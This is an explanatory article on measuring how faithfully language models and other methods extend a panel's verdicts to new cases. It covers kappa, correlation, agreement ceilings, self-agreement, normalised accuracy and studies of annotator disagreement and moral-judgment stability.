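# Testing whether judgments extended from cases match what the original judges would have said

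## What is being tested, and against whom

Suppose five people sit on a website's content-moderation panel. They have read 200 disputed posts and voted to keep or remove each one, and a language model must now decide the next 10,000 in their place. The five panel members are the *original judges*. A *verdict* is a judge's answer on one case, which is keep or remove here and a rating from 1 to 5 on some other tasks. An *extension* is an answer on a new case that some method, here the model, produces from the judges' verdicts on earlier cases. *Fidelity* is the degree to which extensions match the verdicts that the original judges give, or would give, on the same cases.

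Nobody knows what the panel would have said about the 10,000 posts, because the model was meant to spare the panel from reading them. Testers therefore use posts the panel has already decided. They show the model 150 of the panel's 200 decisions, ask it for verdicts on the other 50 posts, and count how many match the panel's. Those 50 are *held-out cases*, meaning cases the judges have decided but whose verdicts are hidden from the method under test. The count is good evidence about the 10,000 only if the 200 posts resemble them. If the panel saw only posts whose removal users had appealed, and the model gets everything that users report, a good score on the 50 is weak evidence about the 10,000. It would be better to have the panel also decide a random sample of the 10,000 before seeing the model's answers.

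Although the panel is fictional, a real one has faced the same mismatch in numbers. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, while Meta made hundreds of billions of decisions on posts, according to Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*. Each ruling applied only to posts with "identical content with parallel context", so the board's verdicts hardly extended to other cases. Darmon and Reed want AI companies to extend rulings much further. An internal court would rule on hard questions about a model's behaviour, and its opinions would serve as training examples for the next model and as a reference set for models already in use. Users could flag answers they object to, but the plan has no step in which the court decides a sample of the model's cases without seeing the model's answers,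 to check whether the two agree.

### Ways of extending verdicts

The most lawyerly method is to look up precedents. For each new post, it finds the most similar posts among the 200 old ones and decides the new post as the panel decided those. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) divides this into finding possibly relevant cases, selecting precedents among them and turning the precedents into a judgment, and tests it with both people and a language model as the decider. The outcome depends heavily on what counts as similar, because two posts can share nearly every word and differ in the one fact the panel cared about, such as whether the target of an insult is a friend or a stranger. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025), which studies image filters, found that retrieving precedents by image similarity gave better overall results than matching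 captions.

The tester can also skip the lookup and give the model past verdicts as examples, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of data. The model then generalises from them in a way nobody can directly inspect. The image-filter paper calls it impractical to put every precedent in a prompt, though 200 short posts would easily fit in a current model's prompt. The examples may also not improve the model's judgments. *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* compared GPT-4o with human raters. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o's best agreement with a single rater was 0.83 without example ratings and 0.78 with them. A model that does equally well without the judges' verdicts is guessing what people in general would say rather than extending those verdicts. Any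 test of this method therefore needs a run in which the model gets no verdicts.

A third method is to fit a formula. Someone codes each post for features (does it contain a slur, does it name a private person, is the writer quoting someone else), and a statistical procedure finds the weights that best reproduce the panel's 200 decisions. In the common logistic version, each post gets a score $s = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$, where each $x$ is a feature and each $b$ its weight, and the estimated probability of removal is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. This suits cases built from set features, like the driverless-car dilemmas in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, which set the safety of passengers against that of pedestrians. Anyone can inspect the weights, but a feature that nobody coded cannot affect the result. Coding 10,000 posts by hand would take the labor the method is meant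 to save, so in practice a language model may do the coding. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) tested a hybrid on synthetic credit card applications, in which a language model identifies the relevant factors and a symbolic procedure argues from past cases. The hybrid beat its baseline only when the new case had a richer set of factors, which suggests that language models on their own can handle a few factors but struggle with many.

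Finally, someone can read the verdicts and write rules from them. In *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), groups draft policies by arguing over concrete cases. The case of a non-native English speaker who uses AI to correct her grammar, for example, can change how a group sees a flat ban on using AI to write reading responses for class. People can publish rules and argue about them, which is hard to do with a set of fitted weights. But this method requires two translations, from verdicts into written rules and from those rules into new verdicts, and either can go wrong. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule to "refuse all cyberattack generation". A model that follows it would probably refuse to help an instructor whose students must attack a simple teaching website hosted by the course, even though whoever wrote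 the rule may never have wanted that.

### The Case Repositories process

All of these methods need a collection of decided cases. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build one. Its running example is an AI system that people ask for legal advice.

The researchers started from 33 *seed cases*, many of them questions from a Reddit forum on legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data and runs ads asks what the company's legal strategy should cover. In August 2023, 20 legal experts met online in six small workshops and considered the seed cases alongside five stock types of reply, ranging from a content warning or a refusal to a specific answer with facts. Experts considered a type of reply appropriate if they had no concerns about the person who asked reading an answer of that type. The researchers wanted to learn the experts'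 reasons, so whatever changed an expert's mind about the right reply became a *key dimension*. For the game company, these included where it operates, what data it collects and whether minors play. A project poster by Feng and colleagues lists 28 dimensions in total.

GPT-4 then wrote variations from a prompt containing a starting case, one dimension to vary, and a number *n* that set how many new cases to write and how finely to space them. With *n* = 3 and the dimension "ad providers' data collection practices", it produced three versions of the game company case: in the first, the ad providers collect no data; in the second, they collect data for themselves; and in the third, they collect data and share it with the company.

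Members of the public take part last, as crowd workers. Each worker sees a case with five replies and rates each reply from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. Workers can also edit the machine-written cases, which catches nonsense.

In a fidelity test that uses such a repository, the original judges are the crowd workers. The lawyers decide which features to vary, but the workers supply the ratings that a model would later extend. Feng and colleagues think that ambiguous cases, and cases on which people take no firm stance, may make weak precedents. Leaving those cases out is reasonable when the aim is to collect precedents, but a test set without them is easier than the questions real users will send.

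Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, reports that nobody had yet used the approach to train or align a large language model, though the team intended to. That statement is older than its date suggests, since Caputo says in the journal version that he first drafted the article in spring 2024. Even so, the University of Washington project's website, which may be out of date, still lists results from its pilot of public ratings as forthcoming and the use of cases as precedents as future work.

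Jin and colleagues have since trained two open-source models on safety reasoning that combined a few simple rules with illustrative cases. They found that this worked better than reasoning from a long rulebook, both for avoiding harm and for answering harmless requests. But their cases were hand-picked or came from the model itself. No panel judged the cases, so there are no original judges whose decisions could be compared with the trained model's.

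### Three meanings of "what the judges would have said"

With a real panel, the phrase still has three possible meanings, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

"What the original judges would have said" can mean one judge's next answer, such as whether a particular panel member would vote to remove post 201. Testing this requires many verdicts labelled as hers, enough to learn from some and hold out the rest. Minutes that record only the panel's decision don't provide these. The tester should also show her some posts twice, because a judge who changes her own answers limits how well anyone can predict them. *Case Repositories* assigns cases to crowd workers at random and lets them take extra ones if they like. This design could show reasonably well how a crowd receives a reply, but it suits this target badly because a worker who rates only a handful of cases leaves too little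 data to predict her next rating.

"What the original judges would have said" can also mean the panel's majority decision. Testing against that requires votes from the same panel on every case, under the same voting rule. A majority can follow a rule that none of its members holds. Suppose one judge removes posts only for slurs, another only for threats, and a third only for publishing home addresses. By majority vote, they remove a post only when it has at least two of these faults. A model that copied the majority perfectly would therefore disagree with each judge on some posts. This is a good reason to record each judge's vote and compute the majority from those, since the votes cannot be recovered from the majority alone.

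Choosing the majority's verdict as the target is also a decision of principle, because it means that the dissenters' verdicts will not count. Caputo discusses an Anthropic experiment in which about a thousand members of the public supplied principles for a model. The principles that most participants chose would govern the model even for users who rejected them. Caputo suggests that methods modelled on juries might remedy this.

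The target can also be the judges' view after reflection. Philosophers use John Rawls's term *reflective equilibrium* for the state a person reaches by going back and forth between general principles and verdicts on particular cases, revising either until they fit. Feng and colleagues hope that a growing collection of cases could help AI alignment work towards something like it. On this target, the panel's 200 verdicts no longer settle which answers are correct. Some are mistakes that the judges would take back, and an extension that contradicts one of those may be right. The tester therefore has to prompt reflection by showing the judges similar cases side by side, letting them hear one another's reasons, and recording a second verdict. Of the three targets, this one takes the most work to check. It is also the easiest to claim, because without second verdicts a defender can blame every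 mismatch on the judges' haste, and the claim can't be refuted.

Much of the published work on AI and moral judgment tests for something looser than any of these. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and argue that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models can match human judgments on curated scenarios. A model can pass such a test without having seen any verdicts from the people it is supposed to match.

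### Accuracy, correlation and kappa

Whatever the target, the tester compares two columns. In the made-up table below, the panel has rated the harm of ten held-out posts from 1 to 5 and removes any post rated 4 or higher. The model uses the same cut-off, but its ratings are exactly one point higher than the panel's.

| Post | Panel's rating | Panel's verdict | Model's rating | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
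| 1 | 1 | keep | 2 | keep |
| 2 | 1 | keep | 2 | keep |
| 3 | 2 | keep | 3 | keep |
| 4 | 2 | keep | 3 | keep |
| 5 | 2 | keep | 3 | keep |
| 6 | 3 | keep | 4 | remove |
| 7 | 3 | keep | 4 | remove |
| 8 | 3 | keep | 4 | remove |
| 9 | 4 | remove | 5 | remove |
| 10 | 4 | remove | 5 | remove |

*Accuracy* is the share of cases on which the verdicts match. They match on posts 1 to 5, 9 and 10, so accuracy is 70%. A method that keeps every post without reading it would score higher, at 80%, because the panel kept eight of the ten posts.

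*Kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two columns were independent. The panel keeps 80% of the posts and the model keeps 50%. By chance, both would keep a post 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time and both would remove it 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.5. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. For the method that keeps everything, $p_e$ is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

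The same accuracy can therefore go with very different kappas. In *AI's ability to interpret unlabeled anatomy images and supplement educational research*, a ChatGPT model and an anatomy expert agreed on 80.0% of their ratings of factual accuracy, with a kappa of 0.651, which implies that chance agreement was about 43%. The method that keeps every post also agrees 80% of the time, but its kappa is zero. The depression study used *weighted* kappa, a version for ratings on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses.

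*Correlation* measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The usual formula compares each rating with the average of its own column, so adding the same amount to every rating in a column doesn't change the correlation. In the table the correlation is 1, although none of the model's ratings equals the panel's and the model removes three posts that the panel would keep.

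A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's ratings and still differ from them in most cases. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recounts a 2023 comparison by Dillion and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues later compared two ChatGPT models with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 situations, in work summarised by Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The correlation was again high, yet the model's rating was clearly off in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. They also bunched their answers, with one using nine distinct scores across the 60 situations and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different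 values. Both models are old now, but a high correlation can hide gaps like these in any model. On a keep-or-remove task, such a gap produces a wrong verdict whenever it pushes a post across the cut-off.

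## How disagreement among judges limits the score

If the judges split over many of the posts, no method could match all their verdicts, so a model that matches 78% of the held-out verdicts may be better than its score suggests. The *agreement ceiling* is the highest expected score that any method could achieve against a given set of human verdicts. It is easy to confuse with *inter-judge agreement*, which is how often two judges give the same verdict on the same case. The ceiling is usually higher, and the arithmetic for a single post shows why.

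### Many judges, one post

Suppose that a share $p$ of a large pool of judges would remove a certain post and the rest would keep it. If a tester draws two judges at random, both remove the post with probability $p^2$ and both keep it with probability $(1-p)^2$. They therefore agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For $p = 0.8$ this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%.

Suppose a method has to predict the verdict of one judge drawn at random. Even a method that has learned $p$ exactly can't predict which judge will be drawn, so its best policy is to give the more common verdict every time. That is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, or 80%. The method does better than a second judge from the pool would, because it never gives the minority verdict. The second judge would give it a fifth of the time, and would then usually disagree with the first.

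A majority verdict is easier still to predict. If five judges from the pool vote, the post comes down when at least three of them vote to remove it, which happens with probability

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2$$

For $p = 0.8$ the three terms are 0.3277, 0.4096 and 0.2048, and a method that always answers "remove" matches the majority 94.2% of the time. The table gives the same three quantities for other splits.

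| Share of judges who would remove the post | Two random judges agree | Best score against one random judge | Best score against a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 68.3% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 94.2% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 99.9% |

The same answers can thus score 80% or 94%, depending on how many judges contributed to each verdict in the test set. Anyone comparing accuracy figures from two papers should first check the number of judges per verdict.

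A real test set contains many posts, each with its own $p$, and its ceiling is the average over posts. A tester who knows only the average inter-judge agreement $a$ can't work out the exact ceiling for predicting one judge, but it must lie within these limits:

$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The upper limit is the larger share $p$ that solves $a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and the ceiling reaches it when the judges split in the same proportion on every post. The ceiling falls to the lower limit when the judges are either unanimous or evenly split on each post, since the two formulas give the same value for such posts. Average agreement of 68% can therefore mean a ceiling of 80%, if the judges split 80 to 20 on every post, or a ceiling of 68%, if they are unanimous on 36% of the posts and evenly split on the other 64%.

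The ceiling is therefore at least as high as the agreement between judges. If a model matches individual judges 75% of the time while they match one another 68% of the time, that is no reason to suspect that the answers leaked into its training data. According to Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Russell Richie and colleagues made the same point with simulations in 2022. A score above the upper limit is more suspicious, although luck can produce one on a small test set. With 50 posts and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is nearly 6 points, so a score of 86% would not be unusual.

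All of this assumes that the tester draws judges from a pool and that the method doesn't know which judges it will be compared with. But if the same five members of the moderation panel vote on every post, a method that had learned how each member tends to vote could in principle match the majority every time, as long as each member would vote the same way if shown the same post again. Only inconsistency in the members' own votes would then limit the score.

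### One judge, asked twice

*Self-agreement* is how often a judge gives the same verdict when she sees the same case again. The algebra for two judges carries over if her two verdicts are independent draws. Suppose she removes a given post with probability $q$ each time she sees it. She gives the same verdict twice with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and the best possible prediction of her verdict is right with probability $\max(q, 1-q)$. If her self-agreement over a set of posts is $s$, the ceiling on accuracy is between $s$ and $(1+\sqrt{2s-1})/2$.

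For a judge who repeats 85% of her verdicts, $\sqrt{0.7}$ is 0.837 and the ceiling on the score lies between 85% and 91.8%. The ceiling is 85% if she is certain about 70% of the posts and equally likely to give either verdict on the rest, and 91.8% if she has a usual answer to every post and gives it 91.8% of the time. Showing her each post twice cannot distinguish these cases, but with four or five showings the tester could see whether her reversals are concentrated on a few posts.

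When there are more than two possible answers, the upper limit is a little higher but never exceeds $\sqrt{s}$. This is because self-agreement is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers, and the square of the largest probability can't be more than that sum. For 85% self-agreement, $\sqrt{s}$ is 92.2%.

Independence is a strong assumption and can fail in two ways. If the judge remembers her first verdict and repeats it to look consistent, self-agreement and the ceiling will both be too high. Self-agreement will be too low if she permanently changes her mind between the two sessions, perhaps because the site has rewritten its policy. Her first verdicts may have been perfectly predictable even though she would no longer give them, so a method scored against them could beat the ceiling without any error or leak.

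### Dividing accuracy by self-agreement

A popular shortcut is to divide the method's accuracy by the judge's self-agreement. The best-known example is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, GPT-4o, and told it to answer as that person. The participants and their simulations both answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and the participants answered them again two weeks later.

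The simulations matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, while the participants matched 81.25% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Park and colleagues call the ratio *normalised accuracy* and report it as 0.85.

That sentence describes the ratio fairly, but the ratio can exceed 1. The judge with 85% self-agreement might have a ceiling of 91.8%, and a method that reached it would get a normalised accuracy of 1.08. A judge who gives her usual answer only 80% of the time on every post has a self-agreement of 68%, and a perfect predictor of her would get 1.18. This happens because self-agreement compares two answers that can both vary, while a good predictor's accuracy compares one varying answer with a fixed prediction.

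If repeats are independent, the survey's self-agreement of 81.25% puts the best possible score between 81.25% and 90.1%, the square root of 0.8125. The simulations' 68.85% is then between 76% and 85% of the best possible score, and the reported 0.85 is at the most favorable end of that range.

Normalised accuracy doesn't start at zero either. In a later revision of the paper, Park and colleagues put the accuracy of random guessing at 35%, which is about 0.43 when normalised. The simulations' score of 0.85 therefore covers roughly 73% of the distance from chance to self-agreement, rather than 85%. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71 in the first version of the paper.

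Averaging ratios can also mislead, because a participant whose own two sets of answers barely correlate can produce a very large ratio. In one check on 100 participants, the researchers deleted 80% of each interview before giving it to the model. On the survey's numerical questions, the simulations' answers correlated at 0.85 with the participants' answers, and the participants' two sets of answers correlated at 0.98 with each other. The average normalised correlation was nonetheless 1.10. Taken at face value, this would mean that a model given a fifth of an interview predicts people's answers better than their own other set of answers does. The individual ratios had a standard deviation of 2.04, which suggests that the average is unreliable.

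The revision reruns the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and drops 27 questions that closely resembled interview questions. With both the interviews and the participants' other survey answers, the simulations matched 72.8% of answers, against about 80% for the participants themselves. For correlations, the revision uses a better correction. The simulations' personality scores correlated at 0.86 with the participants' scores, whose correlation over two weeks was 0.95. The old method would divide 0.86 by 0.95 and get 0.91. The new one gives 0.88, because it divides by the square root of 0.95. (It also corrects for variation between the model's own runs, which barely changes the result.)

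Normalising is harder with partial credit. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building simulations of about 2,000 people, has an average test-retest accuracy of 81.72%, close to the figure from Park and colleagues. But for numerical answers, its accuracy is one minus the size of the gap between the two answers, so answers that are close but different still get most of the credit. The limits above don't apply to that figure because they hold for exact matches.

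### Ceilings for ratings

The square root belongs to an old piece of measurement theory, which suits judges who rate posts from 1 to 5. Treat each rating as the sum of two parts, a true value for the post and an error peculiar to that judge on that occasion. The *reliability* of a single rating, $r$, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between posts. It is also the correlation to expect between two judges. Averaging over $k$ judges divides the error variance by $k$, and the reliability of the average follows from the Spearman-Brown formula:

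$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The ceiling on a method's correlation with the judges' average is $\sqrt{R_k}$, which a method would reach if it had learned the true value of every post. Two separate averages of $k$ judges would correlate only at $R_k$, because both contain error. With a single-judge reliability of 0.3, five judges give $R_5$ = 1.5/2.2 = 0.68 and a ceiling of 0.83. Twenty judges give $R_{20}$ = 6/6.7 = 0.90 and a ceiling of 0.95. The ceiling against a single judge is $\sqrt{0.3}$, or 0.55.

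Researchers often mistake the reliability $R$ for the highest possible correlation, which is $\sqrt{R}$, according to a 2025 analysis by van Bree and colleagues. Reliability limits the share of variance that a model can explain, which is the square of the correlation. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) cite this analysis in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, which studies ceilings for models that predict brain recordings, where the statistical problem is much the same.

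Parkinson, Liu and colleagues collected 3,669 ratings of how safe people would feel in 494 street scenes from Huddersfield, in northern England, for *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026). Two people who saw the same photograph differed by an average of 1.17 points on a five-point scale. To estimate reliability, the researchers split each image's raters into random halves, averaged the ratings within each half and correlated the two sets of averages, repeating this 2,000 times. The mean correlation was 0.356. The Spearman-Brown formula with $k = 2$ converts this to a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of raters, and the square root of that gives a ceiling of 0.72. (The paper gives 0.737, which doesn't follow from its own reliability figure, but the difference is small.) The researchers estimate that the ceiling would be about 0.37 with one rating per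 image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

Their classifier's predictions correlated at 0.125 with individual ratings and at 0.262 with each image's average rating. The predictions were the same in both comparisons, so averaging the ratings accounts for the entire increase. The two correlations are nearly the same share of their respective ceilings, at 34% and 36%.

Disagreement among raters can also be wrongly blamed for a low score. Parkinson and colleagues tried a second classifier that did 44% better on a standard benchmark, but it did no better on the Huddersfield ratings, at 0.250. They note that an outside constraint on both classifiers would produce this result. Disagreement among raters can't be that constraint, because the ceiling of 0.72 is far above 0.26. Their other explanation is more convincing, which is that both classifiers learned from just 49 images, taken in another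 country with a different camera set-up.

A method can't score as high if its own answers vary. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compares image models with people's ratings of how authentic pictures look, estimates the highest observable correlation as $\sqrt{r_{\text{human}} \cdot r_{\text{model}}}$, using the reliabilities of the human averages and of the model's predictions. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the limit is about 0.85. A tester can easily raise it by running the model several times and averaging its ratings, which is much harder to do with people.

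### The leave-one-out figure

Many papers use a different human benchmark. They correlate each judge's ratings with the average of all the other judges and then average the results. Under the same assumptions, this *leave-one-out* correlation should come to

$$\sqrt{r}\cdot\sqrt{R_{k-1}}$$

With a reliability of 0.3 and five judges, the leave-one-out figure is 0.55 × 0.79 = 0.44, while the ceiling for predicting the five-judge average is 0.83. With twenty judges, the two figures are 0.52 and 0.95. Adding judges cannot raise the leave-one-out figure above 0.55, because one side of the comparison is still a single judge, whose ratings are just as noisy.

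Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) report both benchmarks in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*. They asked 304 Americans how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given feature, such as a chiselled jawline, and collected about 17 ratings for each pairing of feature and gender. They then asked 16 language models the same questions. For women and non-binary people, the models' correlations with the average human rating clustered around or above the leave-one-out figure.

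Wan and colleagues present both benchmarks as ceilings and say that models may occasionally exceed them because of sampling noise. That is right for $\sqrt{R}$, but a model can exceed the leave-one-out figure without luck if it is less erratic than a typical person. The leave-one-out figure is therefore not an upper limit, though it is a fair way to judge whether a model does as well as one more human judge would, which is the question behind the alternative annotator test.

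Including a judge's own ratings in the average she is compared with inflates her correlation, because her ratings correlate partly with themselves. If $k$ judges answered completely at random, each would have an expected correlation of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with an average that included her, or about 0.45 for five judges.

Even the correct formulas can put the ceiling too low, because they count every difference between judges as error. Maier and colleagues analyze this problem in recordings from people whose brains respond to the same film or story in lastingly different ways. These differences are part of the average response, and a model could learn to predict them. One common estimator subtracts them as if they were noise, which lowers the ceiling by an amount that shrinks only as the number of people grows. Similarly, if one of a moderation panel's five permanent members is always strict about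 insults, her strictness is a predictable part of the panel's average.

How far a method falls below the ceiling also depends on which cases the tester picks. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six neural networks with people's judgments of how different two faces look. On randomly sampled frontal faces, the six did not differ significantly. The researchers then built pairs of faces on which the networks' predictions conflicted. On these pairs the networks did differ, and the gap between the best of them and the human ceiling widened. A method may therefore come close to the ceiling on ordinary posts because almost any sensible method would.

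### Too few judges per case

The formulas so far take $p$ as known. In practice the tester has to estimate it from the judges who happened to see the case, often only three.

If the whole pool is evenly split on a post, nobody can predict a random judge's verdict more than 50% of the time. Three judges drawn from that pool will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, and will divide two to one otherwise. A tester who uses the observed majority share as the ceiling will get 100% when the judges are unanimous and 67% when they divide, for an average of 75%, which is 25 points too high. On a post that splits the pool 80 to 20, the same procedure gives 84% on average instead of 80%. Because three people can easily agree by chance, a contested post can look settled, and a method already working at the true limit then appears to have a lot of room for improvement.

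Inoshita measures how much the estimated accuracy ceiling depends on the choice of estimator, using GoEmotions, a collection of nearly 58,000 texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.41 people each. The task is to predict the label that one randomly drawn person would give. With the labels grouped into seven classes, the ceiling is 74.2% when calculated directly from the observed label shares and 60.9% when calculated with an estimator built for sparse data. A publicly available classifier scores 61.2%, which is 13 points below the first estimate but slightly above the second, although no classifier should be able to exceed the true ceiling.

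Some labels are simply mistakes. To account for this, Inoshita also fits a model in which each labeller sometimes reports a label unrelated to the text, and removes the estimated mistakes. This raises the ceiling to 80.3% with observed shares, but can lower it with the more elaborate estimators. Across all these choices, the estimated share of the classifier's errors that no method could avoid ranges from 38% to 103%. Inoshita treats values above 100% as a sign that something in the estimate has gone wrong, not as evidence of superhuman performance. The only claim Inoshita thinks holds under every choice is that at least about a third of the errors are unavoidable.

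That lower bound is specific to GoEmotions, and the rest of the paper offers little hope of a single number. One practical lesson is to estimate the ceiling from one group of judges and score the method against another, as Inoshita does. Otherwise, chance variation in one set of verdicts affects both the ceiling and the score. With three judges, though, this leaves two for the ceiling and one for the score. Another lesson is to collect more verdicts per case. The estimates differ by about 5 points on an emotion dataset with about 8.5 labellers per text, compared with about 10 on GoEmotions when its labels are grouped into four broad classes.

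A tester who has only three judges per case can still use the limits derived earlier, because a small number of judges does not bias the share of pairs who agree. On the evenly split post, for example, three judges produce an average pairwise agreement of exactly 50%, which is the correct value. Averaged over many posts, pairwise agreement gives usable lower and upper limits for the ceiling, and three verdicts per case can establish only that range.

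### Whether disagreement is noise

The term "noise ceiling" implies that the dissenting fifth of judges are making errors. Many researchers who work with labelled text reject this. As Inoshita recounts, Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that variation in human labels is pervasive in language data and questioned the practice of scoring against a single correct answer. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had already found in 2019 that people's disagreements over whether one sentence follows from another were inherent to the task. On this view, when two judges keep a post that eight others would remove, the ceiling formulas treat their verdicts as error, but the two may understand satire better or hold a different but stable idea of what harm is.

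Part of this dispute is empirical, but testers can't tell how much of the disagreement is noise without repeated verdicts from the same people. Suppose that in one pool of ten judges, eight always remove a certain kind of post and two always keep it, while in a second pool, each judge removes such a post with probability 0.8, depending on the day. A single round of votes looks much the same in either pool, and the ceiling for predicting a random judge is 80% in both. If the tester asks everyone again, self-agreement is 100% in the first pool and 68% in the second. Knowing which judge is answering raises the ceiling to 100% in the first pool but doesn't change it in the second.

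Some of the disagreement in the Huddersfield ratings may be systematic. Participants who identified as women or girls rated the scenes as less safe in all three of the classifier's categories, though the comparison was exploratory and the groups were small. If the difference is real, an image that happened to be shown to more women would get a lower average rating, and the reliability formula would count this as rater error. Yet for someone building a walking app that women will use at night, the difference would be among the most important facts in the data.

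If disagreement carries information, the tester should change what the method predicts. It could predict each named judge's verdict, as Aida Davani and colleagues did in 2022 when they modelled individual labellers' answers before combining them. The ceiling is then each judge's self-agreement range. Or it could predict the split among judges and be scored on its stated probabilities. A common score is *cross-entropy*, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the method gave to the actual verdict, where lower is better. On the post that 80% of judges would remove, a method that states 80% scores 0.72 bits on average, the minimum possible, and a method that states 95% scores 0.92 bits. Both would have the same accuracy, because both would answer "remove" if forced to choose.

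A less faithful method can even score higher on accuracy. Suppose the judges split 80 to 20 in favour of removing each of many posts. A method that always answers "remove" scores 80% against randomly chosen judges, while one that answers "remove" at random 80% of the time scores 68%, even though it reproduces the mix of verdicts exactly. The first method is better for predicting the next verdict, but it badly misrepresents the whole pool because it leaves out the minority. Park and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in their revised study. Their best-informed simulations predicted individuals fairly well, yet the spread of answers across simulations was only 87% of the spread across real people, and 70% when the model was given only demographics.

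Not every unusual verdict reflects a different perspective, because people also misread posts, click the wrong button and get tired. In Inoshita's comparison of labelling tasks, judgments of irony at first looked harder to predict than judgments of offensiveness. After the correction for careless labels, the unavoidable error was nearly the same for both, about 14%, which suggests that much of the extra disagreement over irony was carelessness. One weakness of the correction is that a model that uses only how often a labeller disagrees with the rest could classify a consistently held unpopular view as carelessness. Inoshita also concedes that with so few labels per text, the effect of removing mistakes cannot be fully separated from the effect of the small sample.

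The choice also affects scores, because dividing by a ceiling raises them most on the topics where the judges disagree most. Wan and colleagues found that their raters were least consistent about non-binary people and most consistent about women, so a given correlation is a larger share of the ceiling for non-binary people than for women. That adjustment is fair if the raters were guessing. But if they held different and stable views of what non-binary people look like, the average rating may describe hardly anyone's opinion, and a high share of the ceiling would only mean that the model had matched that average.

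## How often judges repeat their own verdicts

Researchers can measure how often people agree with their own earlier judgments just by showing them some of the cases again, but those who survey moral judgments to build AI systems rarely do. The most detailed exceptions are surveys about donor kidneys, in which participants read short descriptions of two patients who need a transplant and choose which one should get the only available kidney.

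### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two of these surveys with paid online participants. They recruited 30 people for the first and 82 for the second, and asked everyone to complete ten sessions of 60 patient pairs over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first survey and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients' positions on the screen to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. Many participants dropped out, and the results cover the 19 people in the first survey and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers.

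The researchers chose three of the six repeated pairs to be easy and three to be hard. In the second survey, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86–88% of the time on the hard ones. The hard pairs in the first survey turned out to be easier, at 90–95%. (The paper's abstract puts instability on controversial pairs at 10–18%. Its tables show 10–14% for the four pairs that really divided people.)

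In one hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, supports an elderly relative and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependents and has waited three years. The answers split 53% to 47%, yet the average participant gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Predicting the majority choice for everyone would therefore be right only about 53% of the time, while predicting each participant's usual choice would be right about 86% of the time.

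These percentages measure *response stability*, the share of showings on which a person gave her more frequent answer. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. Her self-agreement is lower, at 64%, because her answers match in only 29 of the 45 possible pairs of showings. Response stability is closer to the agreement ceiling, since it is the score of a method that always predicts her usual answer. It runs a little high when there are few showings. For example, someone who answered ten showings by tossing a coin would average 62%. Judging by the averages and spreads in the second survey, answers to two showings of a hard pair would match roughly 80% of the time, close to the 81% that Park and colleagues found for ordinary survey questions.

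Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of the instability. In the second survey, a pop-up asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the pair described above). Too much information alone doesn't explain the instability either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as the hard pairs did.

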